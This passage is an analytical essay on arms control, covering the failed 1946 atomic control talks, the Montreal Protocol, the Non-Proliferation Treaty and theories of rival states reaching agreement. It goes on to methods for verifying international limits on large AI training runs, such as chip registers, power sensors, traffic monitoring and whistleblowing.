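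The study has serious limits as a guide to arms control. It covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, all of them multilateral and already evaluated quantitatively. It therefore excludes bilateral treaties such as SALT, the INF Treaty and New START. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A small effect in a large study can therefore score as high as a large effect in a small one. A treaty against a rare disaster is also hard to score, because nobody can observe the bombs or epidemics that would have occurred without it.

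The finding about enforcement is also a correlation. States choose which treaties get enforcement clauses, and they may accept them mainly where they already expect to comply. In that case, adding a clause to another treaty would not make it work equally well, and insisting on one might keep states from signing, as Baruch's insistence did in 1946. A clause also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. The Security Council could already legally impose sanctions on North Korea in 2003, but it did not do so until after the country's first nuclear test.

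## What makes states want an agreement

A government compares any agreement with what it expects to get without one. Good inspections and credible penalties make an agreement more valuable, but they change little if the government is content with the alternative. In 1946, for example, the American and Soviet governments each thought they would do better with bombs of their own than with an agreement. Governments also differ in what they want from an agreement. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer lists disarmament, a more stable balance between armed rivals, and advantage over the other side, and notes that policymakers have often pursued several of these at once.

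### American confidence

American officials wanted the bomb partly to offset the Soviet army, as Vannevar Bush had argued in Acheson's committee. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, General Groves would have given up the bomb only once there was an enforceable ban on war itself, and he did not expect one.

Others valued the bomb as a bargaining tool. James Chace writes in his 1996 essay *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that before Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson saw it as a "master card" for settling postwar disputes. Some called it "the winning weapon", a phrase the historian Gregg Herken used as the title of his book on the period. According to Herken, Byrnes turned to negotiation in late 1945 because the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviet government. Other policymakers still expected it to be useful, and even opening talks on international control would have weakened any leverage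 it gave them.

Control also seemed less urgent because officials expected a long monopoly. Groves believed the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to exploit it quickly. The air force thought a Soviet fleet of atomic bombers was many years away. In November 1946 it dismissed reports in the Berlin press that Soviet engineers were copying the American B-29, but three copies appeared at an air display the following year. An American war plan called Pincher assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

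An example with invented values shows how much this estimate mattered. Suppose that, compared with an agreement, the United States gains 3 units from each year of monopoly and loses 2 from each later year of an arms race. Over twenty years, an eleven-year monopoly leaves it 15 units ahead (33 − 18), so it has no reason to accept control. The four-year monopoly it actually had leaves it 20 units behind (12 − 32). But most policymakers looked only about a decade ahead, and over ten years the gains and losses from a four-year monopoly cancel out (12 − 12), so even officials who correctly forecast its length could have seen little reason to compromise.

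American support for control was also shallow. Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if it required no substantial American compromise. Officials disagreed about the veto, but according to OSTI they never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages. Truman appointed Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted the choice.

The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 the scientists who supported international control gave far less thought to the American plans for it than to a dispute over whether civilians or the military should run atomic energy in the United States. The talks had raised public hopes, so the negotiators also had to prepare for failure, and Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame.

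### Stalin's reasons to refuse

Holloway says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin and other Soviet leaders saw the bombing of Hiroshima as directed against the Soviet Union. The historian Vladislav Zubok estimates that Stalin's bomb programme cost more than the American one in absolute terms, which suggests how much he wanted the weapon.

Historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, find little sign that Stalin feared the bomb's effects or an arms race. He expected to catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. International control would have stopped him from catching up. Carnegie Endowment (2005) similarly argues that Stalin would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in an American lead.

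The Soviet Union also had little support in the United Nations bodies that would have supervised an agreement. Skobeltsyn, the Soviet scientific adviser, expected any controlling organisation to be American "in reality". The Soviet government insisted that the UNAEC report to the Security Council, where it had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly, where it expected even less support. According to Atomic Archive, the Soviet government also argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries. American hopes of using the bomb as leverage made this a reasonable complaint.

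Stalin had reasons to negotiate even if he did not want an agreement. Holloway, in the Wilson Center collection, thinks Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch's plan and offer a coherent alternative. Craig and Radchenko add that Soviet officials may have hoped to learn about the American programme. Stalin probably did not expect the talks to succeed because, as Gromyko later recalled, he understood that Truman "would not give up atomic weapons".

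### Five changes that might have saved control

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of 1946 "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, so removing one would not have prevented it. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement, but they list five much larger changes that might have.

The Soviet Union might have wanted an agreement if it had been willing to be the junior power. Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Events after his actual death in March 1953 support this only in part. The new leaders eased relations with the West, but they also tested a thermonuclear bomb that August.

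The United States and the Soviet Union might also have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia if the Soviets had been less expansionist or the Americans more willing to accept Soviet expansion. Disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran increased American mistrust. With fewer disputes, the United States would have had less need for the bomb as a counterweight. But Soviet armies already occupied much of eastern Europe at the end of the war, so this change would have had to come well before the atomic talks.

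Equal strength in both conventional and nuclear forces would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find, but in 1946 it would have required first arming the Soviet Union or disarming the United States. When the two powers neared nuclear parity around 1970, they negotiated limits on large arsenals rather than the abolition that the UN Atomic Energy Commission had discussed.

Leaders who looked further ahead, or worried more about an arms race, would have valued international control more. For the United States, this is the least far-fetched of the five changes, because Bush and Conant gave the government a nearly correct forecast in 1944. But greater American foresight would not have been enough unless Stalin had also changed his mind.

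The last possibility is a preventive strike or other coercion that stopped the Soviet programme. This would have been control by force, and American planners did not know where to strike.

All five changes are large, but that judgement depends heavily on what Stalin would have accepted, and the evidence on that is the thinnest.

### The case for a missed chance

The best argument that the United States and the Soviet Union missed a chance for agreement concerns the autumn of 1945, before either had presented a plan. After Hiroshima, Stimson stopped thinking of the bomb as a decisive advantage in diplomacy. He warned that unless the United States offered the Soviet Union full partnership in atomic energy, it would start "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", as OSTI quotes him. In a memorandum to Truman on 11 September, he proposed approaching the Soviet government directly.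 He suggested that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union might all stop work on bombs, and that the United States would impound the few it had. Chace thinks the two powers "might well have reached an agreement" if the United States had taken the approach Stimson and Acheson favoured.

The timing favoured Stimson. The American stockpile was tiny, and the Soviet spy ring had not yet made headlines. His offer was also more balanced than Baruch's, because both sides would have stopped production together. Craig and Radchenko also believe that Truman was more open to cooperation at the start of his presidency than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

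According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer later criticised the United States for relying on United Nations forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders at the highest level. Summerscales also says the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report before it rejected Baruch's version, although Stalin's published papers do not confirm this.

The main problem with this argument is that Stalin had already started his crash programme when Stimson wrote his memorandum. A mutual halt would have needed verification, and the United States did not know where the Soviet plants were. If the Soviet Union had kept working in secret, the American halt would have helped it catch up. Bernstein concluded that neither government would take the risks the other required for an agreement, which seems a fair judgement of both. A direct approach might have reduced mistrust or slowed the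 American build-up, but it probably would not have ended the Soviet programme.

### How the Montreal Protocol rewarded joining

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Unlike the negotiators of 1946, its negotiators had the advantage that a large country could gain by making cuts even if no other country did. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency estimated that the country would still gain about $1.4 trillion if it made the same cuts alone. These figures cover more than a century and depend on how economists value a life, but the benefits exceed the costs by so much that the cuts would be worth making alone even if the estimates were far off.

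Substitutes kept down the cost of limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals under control. Chemical companies could see ways to replace CFCs in many uses. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. A company that invested in substitutes gained from a worldwide limit, because competitors could no longer undercut it with CFCs.

Poorer countries had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer and had less money for new equipment. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 its members agreed on a fund to pay the additional cost of switching to substitutes. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had held out for financial help, and they joined by 1992.

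The members also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. They stopped buying CFCs from them, then stopped selling CFCs to them, and limited imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains that with these restrictions, each country that joined gave the others more reason to join. An outsider loses little when the treaty has few members, because it can still trade with everyone else. Each new member takes away another trading partner, until a country loses more by staying out than by joining.

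Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining costs a country 3 units and that an outsider loses 0.1 units of trade for each member. With ten members, an outsider loses 1 unit, so it stays out. With more than 30 members, it does better by joining, and each country that joins increases the loss for those still outside. If a fund pays 1 of the 3 units, the threshold falls to 20 members.

This also means a treaty can stall below the tipping point. The protocol's negotiators reduced this risk by delaying its entry into force until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The threat to restrict trade was believable because members benefited from carrying it out. Without the restrictions, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have taken business from members and undone some of their cuts.

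These incentives work less well for weapons. A government that thinks it needs a bomb to survive may accept a heavy loss of trade, as North Korea has, and it can't buy a substitute for the bomb. The incentives were also better at getting countries to join than at making them comply, as the illegal production of CFC-11 in China showed.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

Under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which began in 1953, the United States shared selected nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons (Summerscales). The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended this exchange to its members. In return for restraint and safeguards, it recognised a right to civil nuclear technology and called on members to help one another develop it.

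Offering civil nuclear technology as a reward had a drawback, because the technology also brings a country closer to a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted its safeguards, but the case showed that technical help could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

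For many American allies, protection mattered at least as much as technology. Japan and West Germany could have built nuclear weapons, but the United States had promised to defend them. These promises were the closest equivalent to the chemical substitutes that made the Montreal Protocol cheap to comply with.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. *Is the NPT unraveling?* reports that few people at the time expected everyone else to accept this indefinitely, so the negotiators paired the ban on new nuclear states with a promise of nuclear disarmament. Article VI requires all members to negotiate towards this in good faith but, like Baruch's plan, sets no date for giving up the existing bombs.

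Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the five have not kept this promise. The complaint is fair, although there has been some disarmament. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, by the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, but mostly because the United States and Russia chose to cut arsenals far larger than either needed. All five are modernising their forces, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, has expired.

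The critics disagree about what to do. The Loop's *Nuclear future* calls for independently verified compliance with Article VI, but acknowledges that states without experience of nuclear weapons would struggle to verify disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons gave up their best source of leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. They could no longer threaten to let it lapse unless disarmament went faster. Members can still leave individually, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. For most, the benefits of staying or the drawbacks of leaving apparently outweigh their disappointment over disarmament.

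### Measuring the treaty's effect

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes supporters' argument that the treaty's inspections and shared information make governments less uncertain about their neighbours and make cheating riskier. Supporters also think that domestic politics can help keep governments to their commitments. These explanations are plausible, but they do not show how many countries would have sought nuclear weapons without the treaty.

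Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders can give a misleading estimate of its effect, because countries choose whether to join. Suppose there are 80 countries with little interest in nuclear weapons, each with a 1% chance of seeking them in any year, and 20 countries with more interest, each with an 8% chance. If the 80 join the treaty and the 20 stay out, members will be one-eighth as likely as outsiders to seek nuclear weapons, even if the treaty has no effect.

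Countries do seem to choose agreements this way. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied all 109 states that could join regional treaties creating zones free of nuclear weapons. States were less likely to ratify if they had military conflicts or nuclear resources, which might give them a reason or the means to build a bomb.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this problem. They matched each treaty member in a given year with a similar case of a country outside the treaty, using several characteristics, including the country's estimated probability of ratifying. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, about a sixth of the 6.65% chance for non-members.

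Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that intention, so two countries can look alike in the data even if only one is planning a weapons programme. According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests showed that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

The historical evidence is also limited, because few countries have built nuclear weapons and researchers disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended. Reclassifying a handful of cases can therefore change a study's result. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

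The comparison may also understate the treaty's effect. If a country stays out but feels less need for a bomb because its neighbours have joined, the treaty has restrained it too. The study would count this as restraint outside the treaty. Overall, the evidence suggests that the treaty reduced proliferation, but it does not confirm the exact amount Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate.

### When rivals negotiate

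The same two governments can refuse a deal for years and then accept it. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political upheaval in one of them can create the opportunity. A new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest makes the rival less sure of its earlier judgement, and that doubt is enough even if the rival does not believe the new leader is friendly.

Vaynman describes two ways that this uncertainty leads to an agreement. States that expected each other to show restraint may have relied on an informal understanding. When they become less sure, they "hedge" by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as information exchanges. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement. Greater uncertainty gives them a reason to risk one, but only with intensive monitoring.

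The table illustrates the argument with invented payoffs. If the rival complies, a state gets 10 units from informal restraint, 9 from a lightly monitored agreement and 6 from an intensively monitored one, because monitoring is burdensome. If the rival cheats, the state loses 30 units under informal restraint, 16 under light monitoring and 5 under intensive monitoring, because better monitoring gives earlier warning. Having no arrangement is worth zero.

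| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.5 | Informal restraint |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 | Light monitoring |
| 50% | −10.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 | Intensive monitoring |
| 90% | −26.0 | −13.5 | −3.9 | No arrangement |

A state hedges when its estimate rises from 5% to 15%, and takes a risk on an agreement when its estimate falls from 90% to 50%.

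Vaynman's leading case is the INF Treaty of 1987. On 10 September that year, President Reagan met his advisers to discuss the remaining problems. The main one was verification, and the officials argued about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two governments signed the treaty on 8 December, and it included unusually intrusive inspections.

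The Miami meeting is good evidence for the American side of the argument, because the officials were still uncertain three months before signing and responded by discussing how much verification to require. The evidence for Soviet uncertainty is weaker. Gorbachev's advisers noticed that Reagan was in trouble, but Vaynman acknowledges that few precise accounts exist of what Soviet leaders concluded about Reagan's willingness to accept limits.

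Upheaval alone was not enough to produce an agreement in the years before the treaty. The Soviet Union changed leaders in November 1982, February 1984 and March 1985. A year after the first change, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. This does not disprove Vaynman's theory, because she claims only that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average. But we cannot use the INF case to separate the effect of American uncertainty from that of Gorbachev's own wish for an agreement.

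Vaynman also discusses the 2015 Iran deal and the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. Opportunities for agreement may therefore be frequent, but governments seldom use them.

### Before the technology, during a monopoly or at parity

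An agreement made before a dangerous technology exists doesn't require any state to give up a weapon or a lead. But at that stage governments may not know what to limit, and they have little reason to worry. When Bohr warned Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race in 1944, Roosevelt's main reaction was to suspect him of being a security risk.

In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas, but both sides used gas in the First World War. After seeing its effects, governments banned the use of gas again in 1925. The major powers largely refrained from using it against one another in the Second World War, probably partly because they feared retaliation.

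In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that leaders must feel the danger of failing to agree, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He doubts that every crisis would have this effect, because a government might instead conclude that nuclear threats work. A government may also hesitate to propose talks because a rival could take its eagerness as a sign that it will make concessions elsewhere.

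Early agreement is still possible when states do not expect to want the weapon, as with the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

A state with a monopoly on a weapon has the most to offer in an agreement but the least reason to offer it, while its rivals would rather wait until they can bargain as equals. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s fits this pattern. States that dominate world politics more broadly may want an agreement to stop others from acquiring a weapon. The European Leadership Network's *Commentary pack 2024* (2024) observes that states drew up the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention when two superpowers dominated world politics. They drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests when the United States was the leading power. But American dominance was not enough to bring the test ban into force, and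 the United States has never ratified it.

Parity makes it easier to agree on equal limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union found with missiles in the 1970s. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021), Egel and Vaynman doubt that parity is necessary and recommend exploring unequal deals. The naval ratios of 1922 support this view, at least for a limit that every side could check and that left each fleet strong enough for its main purpose. Egel and Vaynman also find no reason to wait for friendly relations. The two superpowers signed SALT I during détente but negotiated the INF Treaty when relations were tense and the Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk was unresolved.

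Which of these periods is best depends on what states want to achieve. Parity favours limits on existing arsenals, but it usually comes after rivals have built weapons that they will not give up completely. To prevent those arsenals from being built, states have to agree earlier, ideally after they have recognised the danger but before any of them depends on the weapon. For atomic energy, that period lasted less than a month, from the bombing of Hiroshima to the start of Stalin's crash programme.

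## Verifying limits on advanced AI

Developers train an advanced AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished model is a file containing those weights. The developer then needs more chips to run the model for users, which is called inference.

An agreement could cap the compute (processing power) used in one training run, restrict how many chips an owner may connect, forbid some kinds of research, or set conditions for deploying a finished model. Baker and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers might have to test their largest models for dangerous capabilities, or pause work on a model until they can manage its risks. To check any of these rules, inspectors need to know which models, data and code ran on the chips. Choosing rules that would make AI safer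 is a separate problem, which Baker and colleagues regard as unsolved.

Most proposals start with chips because they are scarce, slow to make, and needed in large numbers for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. They estimate that 100,000 NVIDIA H100 AI chips draw about 130 megawatts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can restrict who buys chips and count the operations those chips perform. Algorithms, weights and electricity are less suited to verification, since algorithms and weights take up almost no space and electricity has too many other uses.

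However, permitted and forbidden uses of chips, like those of plutonium reactors, are hard to tell apart. The same chips can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions.

Scher and Thiergart would track individual chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Satellite images can still help check what owners declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two large sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with company announcements and finds inconsistencies. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that such images can distinguish AI data centres from others.

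Limits on research are harder to check, because researchers can test some ideas on far fewer chips than a full training run needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores possible methods but acknowledges that work on verification could also help evaders.

### A training run in numbers

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without international approval. This is ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A run of C operations on N chips, each performing r useful operations a second, takes

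C / (N × r) seconds.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 29 days.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the operations. The table uses Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

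| Chips | Power | Time for the run now | Time for an equally capable model in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1.4 megawatts | 7 years | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 290 days | 32 days |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days |

How fast algorithms improve is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, with a central estimate of 2.8. After two years, a job that now takes 10,000 chips would need about 3,000 at the slow end of this range and about 360 at the fast end.

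Inspectors would therefore face two problems. The first is finding a hidden site. Today such a site would need about 13 megawatts to finish the run within a year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, few enough for intelligence agencies to look at each one. In two years the same violation might need 1.4 megawatts, or about 0.6 if chips keep doing 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. The lower figure is below the one megawatt that Scher and Thiergart mention as a possible threshold for registering data centres.

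The second problem is that the owner of a large declared site could suddenly start a forbidden training run. As with nuclear material, detection and response together have to take less time than breakout. If the run takes 29 days and governments need two weeks to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors have about two weeks to report it, so monthly visits would be too infrequent. If runs shorten to three days, only continuous monitoring could give any warning, and governments would hardly have time to act on it. The developer would still need time to refine and test the model before using it, but nobody can say in advance how much.

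States could lower the cap every year to keep up with better algorithms, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to hold AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip production and perhaps expensive experiments on new algorithms.

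### Four things to check

Under the scheme of Baker and colleagues, states would first declare their large groups of connected chips, called clusters, and what each cluster does. Inspectors would then check four claims:

- the chips did the work that the owner declared;
- that work followed the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large jobs;
- no large clusters exist that the owner or state has not declared.

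A violator will look for the claim that inspectors check least well. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation of each of the first three claims but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a careful violator will use a hidden cluster and face about a 20% chance of being caught.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. The first three use technology and the other three depend on people. The layers are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and most would probably miss smaller jobs.

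### Security features inside the chips

Many chips already have secure boot, a feature that lets them start only with approved system software. In the first layer, that software would record the code and data that a chip processed and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. A second feature, Confidential Computing, lets a chip run an agreed test on an encrypted model and release only the result. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors would learn whether the model passed without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see the test questions.

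These features give inspectors the most direct view of what chips do, but they require cooperation from chip designers and manufacturers as well as from the monitored state. A state could try to extract the secret keys, tamper with chips or get a hidden flaw built into the design. The security record so far is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology.

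The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But nobody has shown that the feature can withstand attack by a government with physical access to the chips. Ansari also notes that the versions available for AI chips do not cover work spread over several chips, which includes all large training runs. If existing chips prove insecure, states may have to replace them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

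### Devices on the cables

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. In the second layer, devices on the cables would copy a random sample of this traffic, and a trusted computer would compare it with the work the owner declared. The owner would have to let inspectors install the devices and might have to share encryption keys. Both sides would also need to examine the devices, because the owner would fear spying and the inspectors would fear tampering.

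A violator might disguise its traffic or send it over connections that the monitoring devices miss. The best devices would have to sit on the fastest links between chips, which often means redesigning the chipmaker's equipment. Researchers also don't yet fully know how to recognise hidden work in the traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record a timestamped hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it, but any change to the data gives a different code. If inspectors later ask about a particular day, the owner would have to produce declared work that matches the stored hashes. The method keeps the data private until inspectors need to check it, but it relies on recording all the traffic, so one unmonitored cable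 could defeat it.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections themselves. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This setup would be relatively easy to build, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Ansari is more doubtful, because developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (another name for weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, so the limits might still slow a large training run, but probably by less each year.

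### Power meters and repeated calculations

In the third layer, sensors would measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and inspectors would use these readings to estimate how much computation the chips did. They would then subtract the declared computation and check whether the remainder was large enough for a violation.

Inspectors would check that the declared work was real by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. The developer would save the model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors would start from one saved version, run the declared code on the declared data using a trusted cluster of chips, and check whether the result roughly matched the next saved version. Inspectors would supply and secure the chips, and the developer would control what information left the room.

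A cheat could declare work that runs inefficiently and use the spare capacity for something else, or invent a training history that passes the test. The sensors' accuracy therefore matters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured it on NVIDIA's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They calculated the most hidden computation consistent with the power readings, as a share of the machines' declared capacity. In the worst case this was 116%, so the readings alone ruled out nothing. When the researchers made hidden work use as much energy as the declared work, they could conceal at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting inspectors repeat the declared work, the share fell to 5.9%.

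If these results held for a declared cluster of 100,000 newer chips, 41% would equal 41,000 chips, enough to complete the 10²⁶ run in about 71 days. At 5.9%, the run would take about 490 days. The extra checks therefore make a large difference today, but if efficiency tripled each year, the 490 days would fall to about 54 after two years.

Inspectors could also tell training from other work by its patterns of power and network use. Ansari reports that software has done this with 95% accuracy, but in data centres where nobody was trying to fool it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a harder case, using measurements of the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 chip, including periods when training was hidden inside declared inference.

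### Following chips from the factory

None of these sensors can find an undeclared cluster. To find one, the technical layers depend mainly on tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, with inspectors checking the location of a random sample.

The sampling formula for nuclear containers can also be used to estimate how many chips inspectors would need to check. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Suppose a register lists 1.5 million chips and a state has secretly diverted 1,100 of them. Inspectors who check about 3,100 chips at random, or about 0.2% of the total, have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

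False alarms are the main difficulty. If 0.5% of the entries are wrong for innocent reasons, such as breakage or an unrecorded sale, the same sample will turn up about 16 such errors and only two or three diverted chips, and inspectors would have to investigate all of them. The method also works only if serial numbers are hard to fake and owners cannot move chips ahead of the inspectors. For chips sold before the register existed, inspectors would have to reconstruct past sales, as nuclear inspectors have had to reconstruct past production.

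### Staff and spies

The fourth layer is whistleblowing. Under a formal programme, staff could see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly in private. The fifth is interviews, in which inspectors look for inconsistent answers. Governments have used both methods and could start them quickly, but the monitored state would have to let its citizens speak freely. A violator could try to avoid detection by using a small, loyal group and rehearsing their answers with them.

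A violation is generally more likely to be reported when more people work on a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence probably frightens the others too. AI may also reduce the number of people a developer needs.

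National intelligence, the sixth layer, already exists and needs no cooperation from the monitored state, although a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source. States without strong intelligence agencies would have to rely on states that have them. Baker and colleagues point out that these layers also support the technical ones, since tampering with thousands of chips requires accomplices who might talk.

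### How long the technology would take

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each mechanism is and how long it would take to develop. Their report is dated November 2024, so some of that time has already passed.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | High | Under 2 years |
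| Sensors for power and network traffic | High | 1–3 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | High | 2–4 years |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Operating licences on existing chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Chips useful only for inference | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Secure processor in a sealed case beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four groups, from ready to speculative, and found that the ones most useful for a treaty were the least mature. Governments can already inspect buildings, meter electricity and read cloud companies' billing records. Counting operations securely inside a chip, proving how a developer trained a model and switching chips off remotely all need more research. A system that lets a training run start only after several governments sign electronically is still speculative.

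Ansari cites an estimate that secure counting inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough new chips into use. If work started at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that chipmaking may have spread to more countries by then, which would make the rules harder to apply. The estimates are expert judgements, and a government that treated the matter as urgent might move faster.

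Adding devices to existing chips would save time. Scher and Thiergart think a secure processor for reporting a chip's location could take one or two years to develop, plus a year to produce and install. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that inspectors could quickly add to existing data centres. The owner would commit to records of its work before knowing which ones inspectors would check. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of the work on several different trusted computers. The records would identify each pass through a model and the chip that performed it, so inspectors could tell training from inference or check that only approved models were running. Inspectors would also cut outside connections, monitor the building and have the chips' memory wiped.

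Practical work has started, but on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the company is building a pilot system for repeating declared work. Amodo also supplied the chip and sensors for the H200 measurements. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an early workshop on verifying AI treaties, attended by about 40 people. The measurements on A100 and H200 chips are useful evidence about individual methods, but they did not test those methods in a full-size data centre or against a government determined to cheat.

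### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, lead author of the six-layer proposal, argued that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those that states had managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation would include secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early system that states could expand quickly when they wanted an agreement.

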